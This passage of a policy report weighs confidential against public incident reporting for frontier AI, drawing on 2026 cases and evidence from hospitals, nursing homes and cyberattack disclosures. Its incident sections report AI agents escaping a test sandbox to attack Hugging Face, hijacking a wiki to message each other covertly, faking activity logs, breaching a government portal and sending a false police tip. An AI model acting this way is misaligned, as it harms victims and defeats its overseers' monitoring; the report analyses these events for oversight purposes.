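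Governments could also make AI companies more transparent. Rules on keeping logs and tracing agents, independent investigators, and protections for employees would all raise the chance that someone else discovers a failure first. Lenient treatment for reporting early would then be worth more to companies, so GovAI's plan to try out safe harbors makes more sense alongside its compulsory measures than alone. The FAA never relied on ASRS alone either. Under its circular, the program doesn't replace any report that other rules require.

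In most of the United States, SAFE has no such rules to build on. Even in California, a developer that reported a near miss like the Hugging Face break-in would be volunteering evidence against itself about an event it had no duty to disclose.

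## Do confidential reports reach people who can act? The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents got into the computer systems of several companies and at least one government without being asked to. The agents' developers told some officials early and others late, and often had no legal duty to tell anyone. These incidents are therefore a fair test of the main promise of confidential reporting, that officials who read a report in private will act on it.

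In Europe, the reports reached an office that soon gained the power to demand more information and used it. In Australia, the first notice went to a public email inbox. California officials concluded that their law didn't require a report on the best-known case.

### What happened and who heard about it

The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when agents built on those models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were behind it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company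 had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not specify which ones or when.

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters the next day that both companies had briefed the European Commission. Meta disclosed a similar escape around the same time.

In an earlier incident that became public later, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with discovering the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew about it weeks before saying anything.

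In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August. The company first gave notice on 10 September, through a public inbox for reports of security flaws, according to *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, from the Albanian news site 24-ore. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, learned of the breach on 15 September. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier that month, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The portal held aggregate statistics, and ministers said the agent had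 reached no individual's data.

In October, Anthropic had to explain both the false tip to the Philadelphia police and its models' attempts to access government sites at various levels, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the UK AI Security Institute was testing agents on purpose and published what it found.

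| What happened | Who noticed | When a government learned | When the public learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki (spring) | Outside researchers | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | By 5 September | Press reports and OpenAI's confirmation; incident report to the Commission |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal (June) | OpenAI, in August | 10 September (public inbox); 15 September (Signals Directorate) | By 24 September | Email to the inbox; government statements |
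| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement; US authorities, on an undisclosed date | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Private briefing; both companies' announcements |
| Anthropic models broke into three organizations (disclosed in July) | Anthropic | European Commission, before the announcement | 30 July | Private briefing; company announcement |
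| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police (July) | Anthropic, in late September | Early October | October | Direct notice to the police |
| Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs | UK AI Security Institute | At once, since the institute is a government body | On publication | The institute's own report |

As the second column shows, the only government body that noticed an incident first was the institute, which was running the test. In the other cases, a victim, a group of strangers or the developer noticed first, and the developer could take months. Officials in a confidential system depend almost entirely on companies noticing incidents and then telling them.

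The institute's findings are also an exception because a government body discovered the problem and published the result without waiting for a company to file anything. It could do that because it controlled the test, but it cannot observe what happens inside OpenAI in the same way.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

On 10 August a committee of California's legislature held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

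Snow was probably right, but one part of the definition makes the question closer than his answer suggests. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, checked the breach against each of the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

The categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for a while.

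SB 53's category for harm from a catastrophic risk fits this type of event surprisingly well. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the statute's definition, which covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The breach was arguably both, but the attack on Hugging Face did limited financial harm and fell short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

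That leaves deception, which has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

**The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every available means of passing the test and nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving the people who monitor it, so the evidence for this element is stronger now than when Snow testified.

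**It must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the design didn't include an attack on a real company, so they think this requirement was arguably met. KQED's summary that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad.

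**It must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models, and the breach was far from causing mass injury. But the statute requires the event to demonstrate an increase in risk, which is a lower bar than harm, and an unplanned attack by hundreds of cooperating agents seems like a good demonstration. A company's lawyer could still decide in good faith that it wasn't enough.

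Timing is the more awkward problem. If California's 15-day reporting period began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, it ended on 5 August, about three weeks before METR's findings on the faked logs became public. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law has its steps in the wrong order, because a developer must report only after establishing that the model was deceptive and the risk had grown, even though reports are meant to help officials find that out.

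The developer is also the first to judge whether it has to file. In this case the Office could form its own view only because the breach was already in the news. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". It is also unclear which companies the law binds. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough for the heavier duties. By that count, Anthropic might not have owed California a report however serious its July incidents were, although its models have grown since.

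If OpenAI had decided to file, the Office would have learned less from the short statement California requires than from what the company posted on its own website.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in making this claim, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which could have revealed some of what investigators later found. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Among the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach, since it doesn't require an injury.

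### The European Commission's answer

The Commission's experience is the best evidence for defenders of confidentiality. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official says both companies separately told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew. The official expected more information and said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

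At that moment the Commission could only make requests, not enforce them. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with a demand for documents. The Office can also evaluate a model and request access to it. A company that gives incomplete answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

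The Commission used the first power quickly. By 26 August it had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic later got separate requests, after the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. Among other things, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

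Officials received a private account, found it inadequate and asked for more, which is what confidential reporting is supposed to achieve. But it isn't clear how much the private reporting contributed. All of these steps came after the incidents were public, and the Commission could have sent the same questions based on press coverage. The private briefings put it at most days ahead of readers of OpenAI's announcement, and by December the process had run for more than four months without a public finding.

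The European rules also have a gap. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but The Next Web notes that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable anyway but that future ones may not be. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, but the next escape might involve only unreleased models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers contest the act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

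In the wiki case, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when. He said such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take. The legal standard is about delay, so keeping the date secret prevents anyone outside the Commission from telling whether OpenAI met it. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied.

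### What outsiders learned, and what they didn't

When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena collected the questions that its account left open, almost none of which SB 53 would have required the company to answer. Some were about how alarming the event was, such as how hard it had been to get out of the test environment, how hard it was to stop the agents afterwards, and whether the prompts or incentives had pushed them towards cheating. Others were about the company, such as how long it took to notice, whether it had seen warning signs and how fast it alerted the victim. The rest were about the future, including when OpenAI would restart the tests and with what safeguards.

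Publication answered some of these questions. In early August, OpenAI employees told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, published an investigation conducted inside OpenAI, which found that around 1,200 agents had come across a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A reader in July could have imagined a much smaller incident, in which one or two agents stumbled into someone else's network.

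OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily, so it could set tight limits on their work. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report "did a good job" but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

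Outsiders therefore know more about the agents' conduct than about the company's, which would be an odd result for any accident investigation. Advocates of publication can point out that everything the public knows came from voluntary disclosure, and the company decided where to stop. Defenders of confidentiality can reply that publishing OpenAI's incident report wouldn't have answered Calvin's question either, because OpenAI would have written it.

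Even so, employees of OpenAI and its competitors used the public facts to ask several of the sharpest questions about the breach, on social media and in blog posts. Arnold and Llerena expect any further investigation to go substantially better as a result. They accept that information hazards and intellectual property are real concerns, and they want governments to be able to pass warnings to the public and to vulnerable companies where appropriate.

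Nobody knows how many similar events have stayed private. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no comparable events, but that this didn't mean none had happened. Meta disclosed an incident within days.

### Australia's decision

By 24 September the break-in at the Medicare portal was public, and The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’* (2026) described the culprit as the first known AI agent to hack into a government website. The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he said they "include mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behavior and cyber incidents.

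Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, which asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The rules will depend on a bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027. Albanese also promised a new regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties. He promised national standards by the end of 2026 that would settle how companies should notify the government.

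None of this so far provides for publishing incident reports. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six obligations for AI companies that the government will consider, including promptly notifying the government of incidents and publishing safety frameworks. As in California, only the safety plans would be public. Companies that report on time can also expect some protection from penalties. The government released the recommendations of its own inquiry into the breach but withheld the findings, so Australians can't read what went wrong.

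The case still shows how a report can be slow to reach the people who need it. OpenAI told a government agency on 10 September and, on a narrow reading, had done its part, but the cyber intelligence agency heard five days later. A designated contact would probably have cut most of that delay. The earlier delay, from August to 10 September, was OpenAI's choice. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was at their discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents.

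Officials were able to act once they knew. They have permanently shut down the portal and are moving its public data to another site. But the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which suggests that notifying one part of government won't necessarily lead another to act.

### Washington's response

The federal government did not require frontier developers to report incidents when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it still doesn't. The federal practices published in October are voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring their channels for sharing incidents. A company that does use them informs officials but not its customers.

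The White House has also assembled an AI task force. Engadget wrote that it seemed more interested in US industry's lead than in regulation, though its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

The FTC has stronger powers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it plans to seek testimony from their top executives. The New York Post reported that the investigation had already been under way for months, so the summer's disclosures may not have prompted it.

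A subpoena could reach the material that METR and Redwood agreed to leave alone, but the public won't necessarily see it. The FTC confirmed the investigation but declined to say more, and its findings would probably come out only if it sued or settled. Some members of Congress, evidently prompted by the publicity, have also demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that this has achieved little.

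### What an office with little power can do

If a developer did send California a report about a serious incident, the Office of Emergency Services would have few ways to respond. LawAI finds that the Office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. The state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The Office could ask OpenAI how its agents got loose and when it planned to resume testing, but OpenAI could decline to answer.

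Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, but he didn't need an SB 53 report to do so. Because the law doesn't address the breach, it is harder to say what SB 53 violation he would be looking for.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a company spends most of the money when it gathers the information, and that society gets little in return if the report then sits in an agency with limited authority. They want states to pass reports on to governors and legislatures, and they find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use of their models. They think information about national security belongs with the federal government, which has the expertise to use it.

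Even a passive office can be of some use to insiders, because the duty to report gives them a basis for complaint. SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that her company failed to report a critical safety incident, if she has reasonable cause to believe it did. But the narrow definition of such incidents limits this protection. After Snow's testimony, an OpenAI engineer who thought the Hugging Face breach should have been reported would have a harder time showing that her belief was reasonable. The state's fine for retaliating against whistleblowers is only $10,000, although a worker could sue for damages.

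The AI Office in Brussels has the powers that California lacks, but it may not have enough staff to use them. Shortly before the powers were due to take effect, The Next Web counted 36 staff in the unit that would exercise them. Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU, gives a similar figure of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the whole office. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so there is about one official for each company's answers.

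An office can send a warning without power or a large staff. Anthropic searched its own logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and within nine days it had announced three break-ins of its own. A one-page message from California to every frontier developer might have prompted the same search. But SB 53 doesn't list other developers among those the Office may share reports with, and in July the Office had no report to share.

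## Does publication make firms report less?

An office can warn people only about incidents it hears about. Defenders of confidentiality expect companies to report fewer incidents, and to say less about each one, if anyone can read the reports. There is some evidence on this, because hospitals, nursing homes and companies hit by cyberattacks have faced similar choices for decades. But the clearest comparison of public and confidential reporting relies on what executives said they would do, and nobody checked their answers against what they filed.

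### When hiding pays

Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it costs the company an amount *c*, mostly from bad publicity and any lawsuits that follow. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability *p* that the story comes out anyway, through a victim, an employee or an investigator. The company then pays a fine *f* for failing to report and suffers further damage *d*, because late exposure drives away customers and makes officials suspicious. On average, hiding costs *p* × (*f* + *d*), so a company that cares only about money reports if

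*c* < *p* × (*f* + *d*)

In an invented example, a public report costs a company $20 million, the fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, and late exposure does $60 million of damage. If a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the expected cost of hiding it is 0.2 × $61 million, or $12.2 million, so the company hides it. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is $30.5 million, so the company reports.

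If a confidential report costs only $2 million, mainly for lawyers and staff time, filing is cheaper than hiding the incident in both cases. The table adds a third case, an incident that will almost certainly stay secret.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Average cost of hiding | Public report ($20 million) | Confidential report ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.22 million | Hides | Hides |
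| 20% | $12.2 million | Hides | Reports |
| 50% | $30.5 million | Reports | Reports |

With these numbers, publication changes the company's decision only if the chance of exposure is between about 3 and 33 percent. Below that range, the company hides the incident even if officials would keep the report confidential, and above it, the company reports even if the report will be published.

The hospital death is probably above the range, since the police and the hospital's investigators would be looking for the source of the gang's software. A model that escapes its test environment but stays inside the company's network is probably below it. The June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal may have been within it, because the portal's operators hadn't noticed anything but OpenAI couldn't be sure they never would. The argument for confidentiality is strongest for incidents like that one.

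The fine hardly matters here because, at a 20 percent chance of exposure, it accounts for only $200,000 of the $12.2 million. To make a public report worthwhile for the firm through fines alone, legislators would have to set the fine above $40 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in any of the three state laws.

Most of the pressure to report comes from *d*, which depends on customers and journalists being able to find out and react. Without *d*, hiding would cost the company at most $500,000 in the two cases above, less than the $2 million cost of a confidential report, so the company would hide the incident from officials too. A confidential system therefore depends on the threat of public scandal more than its defenders usually admit.

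An incident filed confidentially may still become public. If it does, a company that told officials promptly avoids the fine and the charge of a cover-up, but it may still lose the $20 million from bad publicity and lawsuits. With that loss included, filing costs the company an average of $6 million at a 20 percent chance of exposure and $12 million at 50 percent. Both are still less than hiding the incident would cost.

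Publication could also raise *p*, because outsiders who read about one company's failure know what to look for at others. If a public register raised the chance of exposure from 20 to 35 percent, hiding would cost $21.35 million and the company would report publicly after all. Whether publication discourages reporting depends on whether the cost of a report rises faster than the chance of getting caught.

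The model assumes that the company knows about the incident and that its only choice is whether to file. Hospitals show that both assumptions can be wrong.

### What hospital executives expected

*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers at hospitals in six US states. According to HealthDay, Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report harmful errors and allowed some of the information to reach the public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system. The researchers approached 320 hospitals in 2002 and 2003, and 203 replied.

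Most of the executives disliked public reporting. Sixty-nine percent thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even within the hospital, and 79 percent thought it would encourage lawsuits. Seventy-three percent expected it to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it. More than 80 percent wanted the names of both the hospital and the staff involved kept confidential.

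The closest thing to a test of the claim is a comparison between states. Hospital executives in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in states with public ones, according to *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. This supports the case for confidentiality, but only weakly. The researchers asked about invented cases and didn't count actual reports. With only two states of each kind, any other difference between, say, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts could explain the gap. The executives also had an interest in the answer, since public reporting would expose their hospitals.

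Some of the survey's other results are more favorable to publication. In the states that already disclosed reports, 22 percent of executives were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Perhaps they had found publicity less harmful than they feared, or perhaps those states were more open to begin with. More than 90 percent of all executives said their hospital would tell the state about an incident involving serious injury. Publicity seems to affect reporting less when a patient has been badly hurt, perhaps because such cases are hard to hide.

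Far fewer executives would tell the state about moderate and minor injuries, even those they would tell the patient or the family about. Under the frontier AI laws, by contrast, a developer must tell the state about the hospital death but need not tell the patient's family.

### What hospitals reported

Stated intentions are a poor guide to what hospitals do. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found this by reviewing the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the US insurance program for older and disabled people. Its reviewers identified 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals what they had recorded and reported.

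Hospitals gave answers for 266 of these patient harm events and had captured only 94 of them in their own incident systems, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94, and they reported five. The reporting rate was lowest for states, which received reports of one event out of eight. The seven unreported events included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to deaths.

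Fifteen events is a small sample, but an earlier round of the same research found that hospitals had reported three events when the rules required them to report 35.

The inspectors did not compare states that publish reports with states that don't, so their figures can't show whether publicity made hospitals report less. They suggest that much besides confidentiality affects reporting. AHRQ (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US agency for health care research, describes New York's compulsory system as confidential, and New York was among the 26 states with mandatory reporting in 2018. Confusion about the rules probably accounted for some of the missing reports. Staff at one hospital, for example, did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission.

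Most of the losses came before anyone could decide whether to file. Hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of the events, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46 percent of the missed cases, and that in 18 percent the hospital didn't normally record events of that kind. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm, and adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

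An AI developer can miss an incident in the same way. If its staff think of an agent's odd behavior as a bug in the test, nobody will ask the lawyers whether to report it, and exempting reports from public-records requests won't make a report more likely.

### Falls in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a better test of what happens when companies know the public will see their figures. Homes must record every serious fall in regular assessments of their residents, and the federal government uses these records to publish each home's fall rate on its Care Compare website. Families use the site to choose a home, and the fall rate for long-stay residents counts toward each home's overall rating of one to five stars.

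HHS OIG checked the nursing homes' records against hospital insurance claims, which the homes don't control. Its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), found 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them. Homes with the lowest published fall rates, between 0 and 2 percent, had left out almost two-thirds of their falls, while those with rates of 5 percent or more had left out about a third. One large New York home with a five-star rating had reported three of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent.

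This is weaker evidence that publicity makes firms hide things than it first appears, because the published rates are calculated from the homes' own reports. A home that leaves out falls for any reason will have a lower rate, so low rates and missing reports would be linked even if no home were hiding falls deliberately. HHS OIG also did not determine why homes left falls out.

Several details don't fit the idea that homes were protecting their ratings:

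- Homes failed to report 54 percent of falls among short-stay residents but only 27 percent among long-stay residents, although only the long-stay measure counts toward the stars.
- Five-star homes left out 45 percent of falls and one-star homes 43 percent, which is hardly a difference.
- The rate of missing reports ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, although the same website publishes the figures for both.

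The differences by ownership fit this idea a little better. For-profit homes left out 45 percent of falls and nonprofit homes 39 percent. But even government-owned homes, which have no shareholders, left out 33 percent. Publicity may explain some of the missing reports, and careless record-keeping probably explains many of them. Home health agencies left out 55 percent of falls, according to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*.

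For AI regulators, the planned fix for nursing homes' underreporting of falls is more useful than the finding that they underreport. The agency that runs Medicare plans to add hospital claims to its calculation of serious falls, so that a fall can count even if the home's own record doesn't show a serious injury. That raises *p*, the chance of being caught, for the worst falls without making any report secret. Until now that chance has been low, because state inspectors visit about once a year and check only some residents' records. AI regulators have no equivalent of hospital claims, but rules requiring companies to keep logs and undergo independent audits could provide part of one.

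### Cyberattacks that firms kept quiet

Listed companies have often had to decide whether to announce a cyberattack that outsiders couldn't see. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about 0.7 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack and about 3.6 percent in the month after outsiders discovered a withheld one. The researchers conclude that managers announce the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

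Investors may have punished the companies for hiding the attacks as well as for the attacks themselves. If so, part of the extra 2.9 points is the *d* of the model, and late exposure can be expensive. The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, which may be milder or worse than the ones it covers.

The researchers also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. This isn't quite the model's *p*, the chance of a hidden incident coming out, but the behavior is similar in that managers tell the public when the secret has become hard to keep.

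Much of this concerns voluntary disclosure, but every US state now has a data-breach notification law that requires companies to tell people when they have exposed their personal data. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later studied whether insiders traded shares before their company disclosed an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the information first when state law clearly required them to report it, but were inclined to trade on what they withheld when the threshold for disclosure depended more on their own judgment.

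The researchers measured trading, so their result doesn't show that clear laws produced more reports. But it does suggest that a vague threshold lets managers withhold bad news and profit from it. SB 53's test for deceptive models gives developers similar discretion, and would whether the report was public or secret.

Both studies support part of the argument for confidentiality, that firms prefer to hide embarrassing events. They don't show that those firms would have told a regulator in private. Neither study compares public reports with confidential ones, since a listed company tells investors in public or not at all.

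### Device reports that the public couldn't see

Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a program called alternative summary reporting, which let makers of certain medical devices send periodic summaries of known problems instead of a separate report for each event. The summaries did not appear in the FDA's public database.

The program shows that companies will file under a confidential scheme when filing is also easy. A summary of problems that the regulator already knows about takes little work to write and reveals little that is new, so secrecy was only one of two reasons that *c* was low. But because the summaries were confidential, a surgeon who searched the database for a device could see few reports and conclude that it was safe, while the FDA had evidence that it wasn't. A partial register can mislead people more than no register at all, because they may take a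 lack of reports as a sign of safety.

Comparing the number of reports before and after 2019 is a poor test of whether publication makes firms report less, because the form of the reports changed when the same companies had to move from a closed system to an open one. A company that had covered hundreds of events in one summary would now have to report them separately or in some other format, so the count could rise or fall even if publicity had no effect.

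### When firms don't trust the promise

In 2005 Congress created a channel for hospitals to voluntarily share records of harm with Patient Safety Organizations, expert bodies that help them learn from errors. The law protects those records from disclosure. If confidentiality were enough to make hospitals report, they should have used this channel widely.

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) finds that the program has helped some hospitals but has fallen short nationally. Some hospitals are reluctant to share their data because they are unsure about the legal protections. Different definitions of harm also make it hard to combine the reports that do arrive.

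In the model, a confidential report is cheap only if the company believes it will stay confidential. AI developers have reasons to doubt this too. California's exemption doesn't protect a copy that officials forward to a federal agency, and no court has yet interpreted any of the state exemptions. A cautious lawyer might put the $2 million cost in the example closer to $10 million. At a 20 percent chance of exposure, that higher cost would still be just low enough for the company to file.

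Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions is low. They suggest that reporting works better for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when the law adds a safe harbor or some other reward. Both want to prevent theft of model weights, since the developer is a victim too. A developer has much less reason to volunteer that its own model deceived its staff, though officials most need to know about that kind of incident.

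### Employees and companies

The best evidence that fear discourages reporting is about individuals rather than firms. AHRQ's handbook describes nurses and doctors who fear disciplinary action and malpractice suits, and who may report an error only when it has harmed a patient or they couldn't have covered it up. For them, as for a pilot who could lose a license, *c* can include the loss of a career.

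These findings may exaggerate how much companies fear publicity. But companies learn about incidents from employees. In the hospital case, the engineer must tell her manager about the unguarded account before the company can decide whether to tell the state. Publication could discourage reports at this earlier stage if managers who fear headlines make it unpleasant to bring them bad news. Sixty-nine percent of the hospital executives expected this.

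Leaving the engineer's name out of the published report and protecting her job would keep most of the pressure on the company while doing her little additional harm.

Publication is more likely to deter reporting in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one. A company that stays silent faces no fine, and late exposure may do less damage because it broke no rule. Hospitals told outside bodies about only seven of the 79 captured events that they had no duty to report, although this count leaves out anything they sent to Patient Safety Organizations. The argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for the near misses that companies might volunteer than for the severe incidents that state laws already require them to report.

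A compulsory scheme can lead firms to file reports with little substance. According to the handbook, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, believes that people who report because they must may leave out the details. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. If publication made developers more guarded, they might file as many reports as before but with less detail, so counting reports would not reveal the change.

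### No figures from AI laws yet

No government has published figures that could settle the question for reports made under an AI law. The first annual summary from a US state, California's, is not due until 2027. The European Commission has confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but one confirmed report does not show how many companies left incidents unreported.

The summaries won't show whether publication reduces reporting either. If California announces that it received three reports, readers won't know how many incidents went unreported. HHS OIG could calculate that nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of serious falls only because it had counted the falls itself. An AI regulator would need a similar count, perhaps from auditors who look for reportable events in a sample of each developer's logs and check how many the company reported.

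Comparing states won't show much about whether publication reduces reporting, because the same few developers operate in all of them. If New York published its reports while California kept its confidential, a developer would expect the New York version to reach the newspapers and would write both with that in mind. Comparing one state before and after publication would be more informative. New York's office could collect confidential reports for two years and have auditors measure how many incidents were missing, then require developers to publish their own accounts and have the auditors measure again.

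## How dangerous are the details in an incident report?

Defenders of confidentiality also worry that criminals and hostile governments might learn from the reports companies publish. That danger depends on which details a report contains, and it is very different for a report about a stolen model than for one about a refused housing application.

### What each field could do in the wrong hands

The table lists nine kinds of information an incident report could contain. For each kind, it shows who could misuse the information, how long the danger lasts, and who most needs the information.

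| Field | Who could misuse it | Does the danger fade? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Rarely anyone; sometimes a foreign intelligence service | Usually at once, occasionally after decades | Affected people, to recognize their case; researchers, to compare periods |
| Firm | Thieves looking for an easy target | Within months of repairs | Affected people, to seek redress |
| Model or software | Criminals looking for a stolen copy | When equally capable models are easy to get | Affected people, researchers and other users |
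| Who was harmed | Fraudsters and harassers, if names appear | Slowly | Researchers, who need the group but not the names |
| Type of failure | Almost nobody | Hardly any danger to begin with | Everyone |
| Cause | People trying to cheat the system | When the operator changes the system | Affected people and researchers |
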